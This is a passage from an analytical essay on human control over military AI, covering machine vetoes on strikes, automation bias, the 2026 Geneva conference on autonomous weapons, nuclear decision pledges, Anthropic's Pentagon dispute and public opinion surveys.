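A machine could also be allowed to stop an attack but never to start one. Hospital infusion pumps work somewhat like this, since they can refuse a dose above a fixed limit but do not prescribe the drug. In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), Scholz and Galliott propose weapons with a similar ability. A missile might recognise a red cross on a roof or people surrendering, and abort a strike that a person had ordered. Arkin's ethical governor would also work this way if a soldier, instead of the robot's controller, proposed every shot.

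Such a design leaves a person free not to fire, because nothing happens unless someone decides to attack. It also adds restraint that a frightened or vengeful soldier may lack. The machine does not need feelings or an understanding of mercy. If it fails to recognise a hospital, the people inside are in no more danger than they would be from an ordinary missile.

That last advantage disappears if soldiers come to rely on the veto. Suppose a soldier on his own would mistakenly fire on 10 of every 100 civilians he meets, and the machine blocks 70 per cent of those shots, so three civilians are hit instead of ten. If he then checks less carefully because he expects the machine to catch his mistakes, and fires on 30, nine are hit, almost as many as without the veto. If he fires on 40, twelve are hit, two more than without it.

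The veto also puts soldiers at risk. A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at an attacker can get its user killed, and an enemy who knows about the veto can protect ammunition trucks by painting red crosses on them. Armies would want an override, but an officer determined to commit a crime would use it too.

In Abraham's account of Gaza, software proposed the targets and a person could stop the attack. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, makes a person a weak check on software, whereas a machine's fixed veto applies no matter who orders the attack. It is therefore safer for a person to start the attack and a machine to check it. But this works only if the person finds the target without the machine's help. If software supplies the name and an officer presses the button, the officer has only formally started the attack. Armies that bought targeting software to find more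 targets will be reluctant to stop using it for that purpose.

### What the Geneva conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its conferences decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide what a group of government experts should do next. The fullest account of the conference's final document is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the outcome with the earlier proposals.

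| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted text | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

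The experts must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The mandate leaves the nature of the instrument open, as the group's own draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already did. This is some progress, because the group previously only had to collect elements for an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", according to the legal news service Jurist.

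The final document does not name the countries that objected, but reporters do. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. The majority, who wanted a treaty, softened their proposal from a "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the week.

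The American government argued that countries could update a non-binding text more easily than a binding one and apply it at once, that autonomous functions can reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument, although Jurist notes that this includes countries that were only open to negotiations.

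The division is clearer in a 29 October vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, because that committee decides by majority. A resolution urging the treaty's parties to move to negotiations passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the review conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

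The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed on in September. These elements include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, a way to stop the weapon where feasible, measures against automation bias, and a rule that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. According to the ICRC, the experts could not agree on specific prohibitions. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

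The most important detail for compassion is that the definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. A system like the one Abraham describes would therefore probably fall outside the rules, because an officer approved each name. A treaty on these lines could keep people in control of every autonomous weapon and still allow an officer to approve a target after a 20-second review.

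### Nuclear decisions

Governments have made stronger promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The wording matters because Petrov judged a warning and never had to decide whether to launch anything. The three Western powers' promise covers work like his, since a warning informs the decision, but the American and Chinese statement covers only the decision itself. A government could keep to that statement and still replace the officer in the bunker with software. A president might then have a few minutes to judge an alarm that nobody had questioned.

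No court can enforce these political promises, and they do not oblige a leader to hesitate, but they keep hesitation possible. Hesitating is also less of a disadvantage here than on a battlefield, because a country whose missiles can survive a first strike has little to gain from responding within seconds.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A software supplier can also try to keep people in the decision. The AI developer Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

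The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

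The ruling suggests that an American manufacturer can lose its military business if it has enough influence over its software to protect a machine's veto. If the army controls the software instead, it can remove the veto whenever it wants.

### What the public accepts

Several arguments against autonomous weapons appeal to public feeling, including Sparrow's claim that people see sending a robot to kill as contemptuous. Jungherr and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence on this, from a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

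Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of them, such as recommending evacuation routes, did not involve lethal force. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

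The survey measured principled opposition by respondents' agreement with three statements: that no machine should decide who lives and who dies unless a person controls it, that autonomous weapons break basic ethical rules, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how strongly this and other attitudes predicted support, on a standardised scale where zero means no association.

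| Attitude | All six uses | Fully autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition made almost no difference to support for military AI in general. It did lower support for the fully autonomous system, but belief in AI's benefits predicted support about four times as strongly. People who thought AI risky were slightly more favourable to its military use, perhaps because they feared other countries would have it. A survey taken at a single time cannot test that explanation.

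These results make it hard to claim that the public finds autonomous weapons abhorrent in all circumstances. But the question was about a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect more opposition to an offensive one. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of such weapons or of the wars fought with them.

The three statements also cannot be used to tell why people object. Someone who insists on human control may want a chance of mercy, or may only want somebody to punish when things go wrong. None of the statements covers whether people would change their minds if the machine killed fewer civilians, which is the trade-off that Heller offers and Leveringhaus considers.

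The questions about targeting and advice did not include how long a person would have to review the machine's suggestions. Participants who approved of these uses may have imagined an officer studying the evidence. A future survey could test this by telling half its participants that the officer has 20 seconds.
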